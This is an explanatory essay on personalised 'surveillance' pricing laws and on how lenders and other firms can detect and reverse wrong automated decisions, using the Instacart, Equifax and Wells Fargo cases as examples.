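| Price | Chance that Anna buys | Expected profit from Anna | Chance that Ben buys | Expected profit from Ben |
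|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90% | 13.50 | 95% | 14.25 |
| 100 | 60% | 12.00 | 92% | 18.40 |
| 110 | 30% | 9.00 | 85% | 25.50 |

The shop charges Anna 95 and Ben 110. It could get the same result by listing the basket at 110 and sending Anna a coupon for 15, and then truthfully say that it uses personal data only to give discounts.

The FTC's findings show what pricing tools can do, but not how often shops use them to charge people more. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that the staff paper discusses only hypothetical uses. In one, software identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The prices themselves don't change, so a law on personalised prices would not cover it. The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) accuses the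 outgoing majority of rushing them out to get a press release before President Trump took office.

In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies that deal directly with customers, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers may provide better evidence of how common the practice is, which nobody outside the companies knows yet. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that many of the companies suspected of it deny it.

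### What Ben would need to know

A label that reads "this price is personalised" would tell Ben almost nothing, and Anna would see the same label on her lower price. A useful explanation would look more like this:

> You paid 110 for this basket. Our standard price today was 100, and some customers paid 95. Our software predicted that you would buy at the higher price, mainly because you have never abandoned an order and no other supermarket delivers to your address. Both facts come from our own records. You can turn off personal pricing in your account. You will then pay the standard price.

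The standard price matters most because it lets Ben see what the personalisation cost him. The reasons let him check the facts, and the last paragraph gives him an alternative to accepting the price.

Shops would not want to send this explanation. If a shop tells Ben that he never abandons an order, he will start abandoning orders, and the shop's estimate of his price sensitivity will become useless. The worry about gaming is therefore strong here, though it is weak for a loan refused because of debt. That alone doesn't justify letting the shop keep quiet. If a pricing method works only while customers don't understand it, that is a reason to doubt the method, and a strict duty to explain it might end the practice without a ban.

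Challenging the price is also harder than disproving a missed payment with a bank statement. Ben could correct a false fact about his address, but he can hardly prove that he would have refused to pay 110, and every customer has a reason to say the same. His real objection is that the shop shouldn't use the estimate at all, and a reviewer can't settle that by checking files.

Human review would also often cost more than the sum in dispute. At the example lender's salaries, six minutes of a reviewer's time costs about 3.70, which makes sense for a loan but not for a 90-cent difference on a box of crackers. For small purchases, a button that restores the standard price would help shoppers more than an appeal to a person. Human review is worth paying for when the price is large, as with a loan, an insurance policy or perhaps a flight.

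### The Instacart test

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery delivery company Instacart charged people different prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 shoppers in four cities took part. The shoppers put the same items from the same shop into their carts at the same time, without buying them, so changes in demand couldn't explain the differences in price. A presentation with the same title (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) adds that there were five tests and that the volunteers took screenshots of the prices.

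Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. A box of crackers at one Seattle shop was $3.99 for some people and $4.89 for others, 23% more, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). Totals for the same basket varied by an average of 7%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*, which also repeats the researchers' estimate that this could cost a typical family as much as $1,200 a year. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because a family would have to get the higher prices week after week, which is unlikely if Instacart assigned them at random.

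Instacart called the price differences negligible and said they came from randomised tests, not surveillance pricing, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). The test that found the differences can't refute this, because it measured the prices and not the reasons for them. If Instacart was right, an honest explanation of the $4.89 price would have been that the company was running an experiment and the shopper was in the expensive group. A law that covers only prices based on personal data wouldn't require even that explanation. But companies also use random tests to measure price sensitivity, so the results could be used to set personalised prices later.

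Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the tests, less than two weeks after the findings came out. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the programme as a way for grocers to learn what customers would pay. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) attributes the decision to the publicity and an FTC investigation. But the company told Consumer Reports that shops and food brands could still use its platform to test promotions and discounts on customers, and a discount for some shoppers leaves the others paying more.

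No individual shopper could have discovered any of this, because each of them saw only one price.

### Laws that require a label

In the European Union, a company that sells online must tell consumers before they buy if it personalised the price by automated decision-making. This duty, in Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive, has applied since May 2022. It doesn't cover prices that merely move with demand. The company doesn't have to say which data it used, whether the price went up or down, or by how much.

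The GDPR requires an explanation of the logic only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as Inside Privacy notes. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines suggest that a price could have such an effect if it is high enough to effectively shut someone out. An extra 10 on groceries won't qualify, so Ben has no right to an explanation of the logic or to human intervention. He can still ask for a copy of his data, which might reveal what the shop has inferred about him. EU equality law prohibits charging people more because of their sex or ethnic origin, whatever the label says. The AI Act's high-risk list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of groceries.

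New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires companies that personalise prices to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters near the price. The attorney general enforces the Act and can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The Act exempts insurers and many financial companies, and it allows ride-hailing apps to use a passenger's location to calculate the distance and time of a trip.

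The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, arguing that the state was violating retailers' freedom of speech by forcing them to attach a misleading and alarming message to prices that were often discounts. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case that October, and the Act took effect in November. American courts give states more room to compel speech when a company only has to disclose plain facts about its own product, and Rakoff held that the sentence was factual and reasonably served the state's interest in informing shoppers. The retailers did have a point about its usefulness, because the sentence is true for both Anna and Ben but sounds like a warning, which might send Anna to a shop that charges more.

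### The notice that borrowers get

American lenders have had to tell customers more about prices, and for longer. Since 2011, a lender that uses a credit report must send a *risk-based pricing notice* to any customer whose terms are materially worse than those a substantial share of its customers get. This rule, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers personal loans but not business loans. It partly fills the gap that Regulation B leaves for borrowers who accept worse terms than they asked for.

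The lender can find the credit score that about 40% of its borrowers exceed and send the notice to everyone below it, rather than compare every borrower with every other. The example lender makes 600 loans a day, so about 360 borrowers would get a notice. It states that the lender used their credit report and that their terms may be worse than those for people with better credit histories. Like a refusal letter, it also gives their score and the key factors behind it, and explains how to dispute errors in the report.

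The notice doesn't include the better rate or how much each factor cost the borrower. A lender can also avoid sending it by giving every applicant their credit score with some general information, and then none of them learns whether their own terms were worse. Borrowers can't sue over a missing notice, and they aren't entitled to have an employee reconsider the rate.

Insurers must send a notice when a credit report leads them to charge someone more. A new customer has no earlier price to compare, so the US Supreme Court decided in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that "more" means more than the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored the credit score. The same test would suit a shop. Ben's standard price is the one he would get if the software had no information about him.

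### The bans of 2026

In April 2026 Maryland became the first US state to ban personalised grocery prices, but its law left this comparison out. The law, in force since 1 October, bans only the use of personal data to set *higher* prices and doesn't define a standard price. Consumer Reports points out that a shop can therefore market everything as a discount, as the example shop did with Anna's coupon. The law also exempts loyalty programmes and subscriptions, and doesn't cover prices aimed at narrow groups instead of individuals. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 45 days to fix the violation.

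Connecticut followed in June by banning surveillance pricing by shops and delivery services, according to Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right* (2026). New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July, is the strictest of the three on its face. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* explains that it bans any variation in grocery prices based even partly on personal data, for groups as well as individuals, and lets shoppers sue, including in class actions. The law takes effect in August 2027. A shopper must still suspect something before suing, but unlike a label, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, as the families suing UnitedHealth found.

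New York's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June. According to IBTimes UK, it would set penalties of $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for repeat ones, and require companies to disclose their use of automated pricing. Legislators removed shoppers' right to sue from the bill. By mid-November Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it, and advocates worried that she would weaken it if she did. New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. The city's bill still allows what the council calls legitimate and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students and veterans. Seattle had adopted a ban in October.

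California came closest to requiring shops to give reasons for personalised prices. Assembly Bill 2564 would have banned them from using personal information to customise prices, but supporters said they could still give discounts if they explained who was eligible (KALW, *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing*, 2026). Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, expected honest explanations to put people off. A customer who learned that a shop had cut the price of diapers because it knew she needed them might go elsewhere. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would restrict personalised discounts. Both houses passed versions of the bill, but the Assembly didn't hold the final vote before the session ended on 31 August (Novak, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*, 2026).

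Outside groceries and retail, Colorado's new Act covers a few prices for services such as loans. China's ban on unreasonable price differences is broader than any of the American bans, but vaguer.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an EU-wide consumer law, on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The company wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. Vulnerability means disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment, so Ben wouldn't qualify just because he has no other supermarket.

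Another problem with the knowledge test is that a company can exploit a vulnerability it has never identified. Its software can learn that people who shop at three in the morning accept higher prices without anyone at the company knowing that many of them are ill. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, had asked for a much broader rule against pricing based on tracking or profiling, with some exceptions.

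The proposal would also give customers a right to human customer service when problems arise in an ongoing contract and other means haven't worked (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A subscriber might use it to complain about a price, but a shopper looking at a one-off offer couldn't, and it isn't clear that the employee would have to change the price. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

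| Rule | Is the customer told that the price is personal? | Is the customer told why? | Is there a person to appeal to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Yes | No | No, unless the price is high enough to trigger the GDPR's safeguards |
| New York's disclosure act | Yes | No | No |
| US risk-based pricing notice | Often | Partly, through the main factors behind the credit score | No, but the borrower can dispute errors in the credit report |
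| Maryland's grocery ban | No | No | No |
| New Jersey's grocery ban (from August 2027) | No | No | No, but the shopper can sue |
| New York State's One Fair Price Act (unsigned in mid-November) | Yes, if the company uses automated pricing | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | No new duty | No | Only for problems in an ongoing contract |

### Do personalised prices help poorer buyers?

Economists often defend price differences because they can bring in customers whom a single price would exclude. Suppose the example shop has equal numbers of customers like Anna and Ben and must charge everyone the same price. It expects to earn 34.50 from each pair at a price of 110, 30.40 at 100 and 27.75 at 95, so it charges 110 and Anna will probably go without. With personalised prices, the shop offers Anna a price of 95 and still charges Ben 110.

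The result changes if the shop has three customers like Anna for every one like Ben. The best single price is then 95, which earns 54.75 from every four customers, slightly more than the 54.40 it would earn at 100. Personalised prices would not help Anna, and Ben would pay 15 more. The software, the data and both shoppers are the same in the two cases, so whether personalisation helps anyone depends on what the shop would otherwise have charged, which an outsider rarely knows.

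Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, economists at the University of Chicago, tested personalised prices in an experiment with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs, and published the results in 2023. They found that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price, but customers as a whole would be worse off because the others would lose more than these customers would gain. The customers were businesses, so the results are weak evidence about families buying food.

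The argument also depends on poorer people being more sensitive to price. They often are, since they have more reason to shop around. But a person with no car, one shop nearby and no time to compare prices may have to accept a high price, and software designed to identify customers who won't leave will pick them out. In a similar case, prosecutors in California alleged that Target's app showed customers lower prices in the car park than inside the store, where they were less likely to leave. Target paid $5 million to settle in 2022.

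The privacy objection applies even to customers who get a discount, because personalised prices give companies another reason to collect their personal data. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schwartz (2026) treats these prices as one product of the constant collection of people's browsing history and location. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers used to be essentially anonymous when a shop set its prices, and that personalisation takes this advantage away from them.

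Public discounts for students or pensioners can achieve some of what the economists want without profiling anyone. Customers can see the rule, check whether they qualify and complain to a cashier if they don't get the discount. These discounts are cruder, because some pensioners are rich and some poor people are neither students nor pensioners. A shop with personal data could target its discounts better, but most of these laws don't require it to target poor customers rather than those about to leave.

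Letting every customer choose the standard price would protect Ben without a ban, if the shop didn't respond by raising that price. If the shop has as many customers like Ben as like Anna, it would have a strong incentive to set the standard price at 110.

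## How can a wrong decision be undone?

If a shop overcharged Ben by mistake, it could undo most of the harm by refunding the difference. The New Zealand bank ASB failed for years to apply some customers' insurance discounts and fee exemptions, then refunded about NZ$4.7 million to more than 25,000 of them, according to MPA's *ASB hit with $2.1m penalty after overcharging 25,000 customers*. The average refund was less than NZ$190.

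A wrongly refused loan is harder to put right. Approving the loan *reverses* the decision, but the lender also has to *repair* the effects of the refusal in the meantime. If the example applicant borrowed 5,000 elsewhere at 19% instead of 12%, the lender could take over that loan and pay back the extra interest, which is up to 350 a year, but it can't give back the flat. The lender also needs a *look-back*, which is a search for everyone else harmed by the same fault. If it only approves one applicant on appeal, it will refuse the next person for the same bad reason.

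### How quickly a fault spreads

Suppose the credit bureau's data feed develops a fault and wrongly reports a missed payment for 40 of the lender's 1,000 daily applicants. The lender refuses 20 of them because of it, on top of its usual 20 wrong refusals a day. The fault harms 60 people if the lender finds it in 3 days and 600 if it takes 30.

Refusals rise from 400 to 420 a day, which is hard to notice because the number varies anyway. If each applicant has a 40% chance of refusal, the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation, is √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 15.5 a day. A common rule is to investigate when the average has moved by three standard deviations. The number of days this takes is roughly

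days = (3 × daily standard deviation ÷ daily change)²

An extra 20 refusals a day would take between five and six days to stand out from normal variation. The lender would detect the problem sooner by counting applicants whose files show a missed payment. If there are normally 150 of them a day, the standard deviation is about 11, so 40 extra would stand out on the first day.

Counting reveals only changes, though. If the feed had been wrong since the lender first connected to it, the false missed payments would look normal, and the lender would have to find the fault through appeals and random audits.

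### What a look-back needs

After 30 days the lender has refused 12,600 people, and it has to find the 600 whom the faulty feed harmed. This takes little work if the lender has good records. It gets corrected data from the bureau, puts them into all 30,000 applications and reruns the model as it was on the day of each decision. It then lists everyone whose refusal becomes an approval and everyone who should have had better terms.

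To do this, the lender must have stored several things for each case:

- the data the model used, and where each item came from
- the version of the model, the cut-off and the fixed rules
- the score and the outcome
- the reasons it gave the applicant
- what any reviewer did, and why

The lender should first rerun the old model on the old data. If the score differs from the one on record, the records are incomplete and the rest of the exercise is unreliable. The lender also needs the stored reasons, because some people it would have refused anyway received a letter blaming a missed payment that never happened. They still don't get a loan, but they need a new letter, or they may spend months trying to fix the wrong problem. The reviewers' notes show which files have already been corrected and how many false records the reviewers accepted.

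A faulty model is harder to deal with than a faulty data feed. If a model penalised missed payments too heavily, the lender has to correct that fault, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and rerun its archive to find the people harmed. Using its newest model instead would also pick out people who weren't harmed by the fault but whom the new model happens to score higher, because two equally good models will disagree about many people near the cut-off.

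If an AI agent built on a language model made the decisions, rerunning the same file may produce different answers, and the supplier may have retired the version the lender used. The lender would need to store the agent's full input and output. It would also have to decide, before rerunning any files, how many approvals in ten reruns count as evidence of a wrong refusal.

Without these records, the lender could only write to all 12,600 people and invite them to apply again. If one in ten reapplied, about 60 of the 600 would get their loans.

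### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Two of the best-documented faults of this kind happened in ordinary software, not in AI. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The CFPB (2025) found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use. Some of the data behind the scores depend on dates, and the new code used a fixed date instead of the current one. For example, if a scoring model counts payments missed in the past year, a payment missed 14 months ago should no longer matter. But if the code uses a date six months ago as today's date, the payment looks 8 months old and still counts.

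Equifax discovered the error that month and had fully fixed it by 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. The company's analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including about 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax had earlier announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by at least 25 points, a figure that probably included scores that went up. It also said that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision.

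That may be true, because a lower score changes a decision only if it crosses a lender's threshold. But Equifax didn't know each lender's thresholds, and the lenders didn't know which scores were wrong, so nobody could identify the people harmed without combining the two sets of records. Equifax advised anyone who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender, but an ordinary applicant had no way to know whether it had.

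Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, warned its clients on 1 June that about 12% of the scores released in the period might be wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. That was almost eight weeks after the fix, and many people with a worse rate would already have signed their loan agreements. A lender could require its suppliers by contract to report a fault within a day and send a list of the affected records.

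Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the rates they should have had. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General reports that "dozens" did so, although scores shifted downward for about 51,000 people in that state alone. Lenders had little reason to search their files for customers affected by Equifax's error. The offer also did nothing for people whom lenders had refused, since they had no rate to adjust.

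Another coding error at Equifax that month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November, about seven months later.

In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for the wrong scores and for mishandling disputes (CFPB summary page, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). About four million affected people may get money from a $100 million class action settlement, which a federal court preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026 (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting*, a page by Gibbs Mura, one of the law firms that brought the case.

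If everyone claimed, the settlement would pay each person $25 before legal costs. Only people who send in a claim form within 90 days of the notice date will be paid, so the actual payments should be larger, but people who overlook or ignore the letter will get nothing. Anyone who stays in the settlement gives up the right to sue over the error, so someone who lost a mortgage because of it might do better to opt out.

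### Wells Fargo's mistaken refusals

A loan modification changes the terms of a mortgage so that a struggling borrower can keep the home. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used software to decide who qualified. A formula in the software overstated attorneys' fees, so the bank turned down some borrowers who did qualify.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), which Wells Fargo accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the bank noticed the fee error in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it hadn't prevented anyone from getting a loan modification. The bank tried to correct the fees anyway, but in March 2018 it found that the correction had failed and that it was still turning away qualified borrowers. In 2013, the bank could have tested its conclusion directly by rerunning the old refusals with the correct fees.

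Wells Fargo first reported that it had wrongly denied or failed to offer mortgage modifications to 625 customers, about 400 of whom lost their homes. It believed then that the problem had ended in October 2015, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo says error cost more people their homes than first thought*. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank then extended its review to April 2018 and found 870 cases in total, about 545 of which ended in foreclosure. Most of the additional cases presumably came after the failed fix, which is a good reason for a review to continue past the date when a company thinks it solved the problem. The 2022 order covers many more, about 3,200 accounts and $77.2 million in payments, though it seems to count a wider range of wrong outcomes.

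Reversing these decisions was mostly pointless because the bank had already sold the homes. Compensation required estimating what each family had lost, and the two sides disagreed about the method. The bank wanted to value each home at the time of foreclosure. House prices had collapsed by then, and many owners owed more than their homes were worth, so by this method they had lost little or nothing.

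In *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement for 510 borrowers in October 2020. Their expert had estimated their losses at $65 million. The bank had already paid $15 million and added $18.5 million in the settlement, from which the lawyers took nearly $4.9 million in fees and expenses. The borrowers received at most 44% of the estimate, but avoided the risk of losing at trial. A supplemental settlement later provided more than $21.8 million for additional borrowers who had lost their homes, according to Orrick (2021).

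Under the settlement, each borrower automatically got a cheque for at least $14,000 for economic losses, based mainly on the size of their unpaid loan. Borrowers had to apply for compensation for severe emotional distress, and only 121 did, about a quarter of those who had received a notice. Some of the others may not have suffered severe distress, but the gap suggests that a company that knows whom it harmed should pay them without requiring an application.

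In August 2020 the administrator still hadn't reached 16 of the borrowers, four of whom turned out to be dead. The judge made the parties search again and keep the unclaimed money for the missing borrowers instead of sharing it among the others, as originally planned.

### Designing decisions that can be undone

A decision is recoverable only if the company can notice and correct the mistake before the harm becomes permanent:

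time to notice + time to correct < time until the harm is permanent

The Wells Fargo error lasted eight years, much longer than a foreclosure sale takes. A company can correct errors sooner or allow more time before it takes a step that is hard to reverse.

The easiest precaution against a bad software change is to run the new version alongside the old one for a few days, on the same applicants, while only the old one is used for decisions. If Equifax had done this, it would probably have seen scores changing when nothing about the customers had changed.

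The lender can also release a new version in stages, for instance to 5% of applicants first. If the lender finds faults by counting, this reduces the harm done while a fault is being corrected, but not the harm done before it is found. Suppose a new version of the lender's software, rather than the bureau's feed, adds the false missed payments. With 5% of applicants, the fault harms one person a day instead of 20, but takes 20 times as long to detect. By the formula above, about 14 people are harmed before the lender finds it in either case. If engineers then need ten days to correct the fault, it harms 200 more people at full scale and 10 at 5%.

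If the lender can return to the previous version of its model immediately, it doesn't have to wait for a correction. To do this, it must keep the old model and the data it needs in working order, and give someone the authority to switch. Going back doesn't help if the fault is in the data feed, because the old model would use the same false records. The lender would then have to use the last good copy of the data or send the affected cases to staff.

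Decisions can go wrong even when neither the software nor the feed has changed. Early in the pandemic, FICO's AI tools for detecting card fraud mistook a surge in online shopping for fraud (Reuters, *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, 2022). Many customers had changed how they shopped at the same time, so an older version trained on similar records would probably have made the same mistake.

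A provisional outcome gives people time to object. If a lender would refuse a loan because of one missed payment, it can ask the applicant about that payment first. Wells Fargo had to adopt a similar approach to suspected fraud. Until October 2016, it typically froze all of a customer's accounts if it suspected that the customer had deposited a fraudulent cheque or transfer. The freezes lasted at least two weeks on average. They affected more than a million customers, and the bank is paying them over $160 million. It now holds only the suspect deposit when that is enough to stop the fraud, so a wrong suspicion blocks one payment rather than all the money in the customer's accounts.

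Grace periods work in the same way. *How Policyholders Can Press For Narrower AI Exclusions* (Crawford, 2026) describes an agreement that Pennsylvania's attorney general announced with the car insurer GEICO on 22 May 2026. GEICO used an AI-enabled tool to select a new customer for a further check, then cancelled the policy without adequate notice, so the customer was uninsured without knowing it. The selection may have been correct, and the harm came from the lack of adequate notice. GEICO could restore the cover afterwards, but if the customer had crashed while uninsured, it would have had to treat the policy as if it had never ended to undo the harm. A 30-day grace period after a clear warning would have given the customer time to object or buy another policy.

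These delays cost money. A hold on a single deposit may let a fraudster empty the rest of the account, and an insurer with a grace period must pay for accidents it didn't want to cover. Lenders find a wrong approval harder to reverse than a wrong refusal, because they can't easily get the money back from someone who has spent it. That explains why they automate refusals more readily than is good for applicants.

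Some outcomes can't be made provisional, and a company should not let software make the final decision on those. The clearest example is the sale of someone's home. Before each sale, an employee could recalculate by hand whether the borrower qualified for a loan modification. At 20 minutes a case, this would cost very little compared with the value of a house.

### Why triage is different

If an emergency department wrongly puts a patient near the back of the queue, the harm may become permanent within minutes. One patient had a seizure about 20 minutes after a nurse disagreed with the KATE triage tool. A nurse who corrects a ranking two hours later can move the patient to the front, but an infection will have had two more hours to spread.

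Better appeals processes are of little use in triage. It makes more sense to have nurses recheck waiting patients at fixed intervals, so that mistakes don't last, and to give doubtful cases the more urgent level. A hospital that does this will over-triage more people, so it has to decide how much extra waiting it will accept to avoid missing one serious illness.

A look-back at past triage decisions can still help patients if it is done quickly. If a hospital finds that its tool misread blood pressure for a day, a nurse could call the patients who were ranked too low and sent home, and tell them that evening to come back. Six months later, a list of those patients would be useful mainly for legal claims.

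Wrong decisions about health cover are generally easier to undo than those in triage but harder to undo than those in lending. If an insurer wrongly stops paying for rehabilitation and the family pays instead, as Gene Lokken's did, the insurer can refund them, but it can't repair the harm to a patient who couldn't afford to continue. The insurer could keep paying until the appeal ends. It would lose money on weak appeals, and more people would probably appeal, so it might reasonably limit this to care already under way.

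### What the law offers afterwards

Article 16 of the GDPR lets the example applicant make the bureau correct the false missed payment. Article 19 then requires the bureau to tell everyone who received the record from it about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. While the bureau checks the disputed record, the applicant can use Article 18 to restrict what the bureau does with it. None of these articles obliges the lender to decide again. To get a new decision, the applicant needs either the right to contest the original one or the lender's goodwill.

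Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial harm caused by a breach of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must show actual harm, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The applicant would also have to show that the refusal resulted from a breach, such as the use of inaccurate data. If the model underestimated the applicant from correct data, the lender may not have breached the GDPR. Few people would sue over 350 in extra interest, so a collective action by a consumer group is more realistic. The look-back would give the group a list of victims, so a company's lawyers may advise against doing it. Regulators could counter this by reducing fines for companies that search for their victims and pay them promptly.

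In the United States, a credit bureau must investigate a disputed record free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information. It must delete anything it can't verify and, if the person asks, notify lenders that received the record in the past six months of the deletion. The CFPB found that Equifax often followed the instructions of the company that supplied the record, and sometimes failed to look at the documents people sent. It told some people both that it had verified a record as accurate and that it had deleted it. It also sent about 250,000 people letters saying that an investigation was still in progress when it had ended. A person can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act without proving a loss.

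The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product's complexity makes one excessively difficult for the victim to prove. A patient injured because triage software misread a blood pressure could claim against its maker, though the maker might argue that the nurse should have noticed the error.

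Refusing a loan causes purely financial loss, which the Directive does not cover. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some other claims about harmful AI decisions easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A borrower wrongly refused a loan in the EU therefore has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law, or national contract or negligence law.

### Keeping enough records but not too many

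A look-back depends on stored data, but the GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The example lender refuses 146,000 people a year. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep the records of a personal loan application for 25 months, so the lender would hold the financial details of about 300,000 refused applicants. Thieves could steal and use those details, and Equifax has already had a large data breach.

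Deleting records early also prevents a lender from rerunning older decisions. The Wells Fargo error ran for about 98 months. A lender with a similar fault that kept its records for 25 months could rerun only about a quarter of the decisions. If it kept logs for six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will require, it could rerun about 6%.

Deleting a false record completely can let it return. When Equifax removed a false record after a dispute, it normally kept a hidden trace so that its system would recognise the record if a debt collector sent it again. According to the CFPB, Equifax sometimes erased the record entirely, so the false debt could reappear. The order requires Equifax to keep a single record of each dispute for three years, including everything that the person and the supplier of the data sent, and to be able to search and export these records for any group of consumers.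 Equifax has to keep telephone recordings for only a year.

The lender can similarly keep the thirty inputs that its model used, discard the rest of the credit report, replace names with codes, and store the key separately. Marketing staff should have no access. Old versions of the model normally contain little or no personal data, so the lender can keep them indefinitely. It should keep the personal records for as long as a refused applicant could still bring a claim, since after that a look-back could rarely lead to compensation. If someone asks the lender to erase their file earlier, it can tell them that it would then be unable to find them if it discovered a fault.
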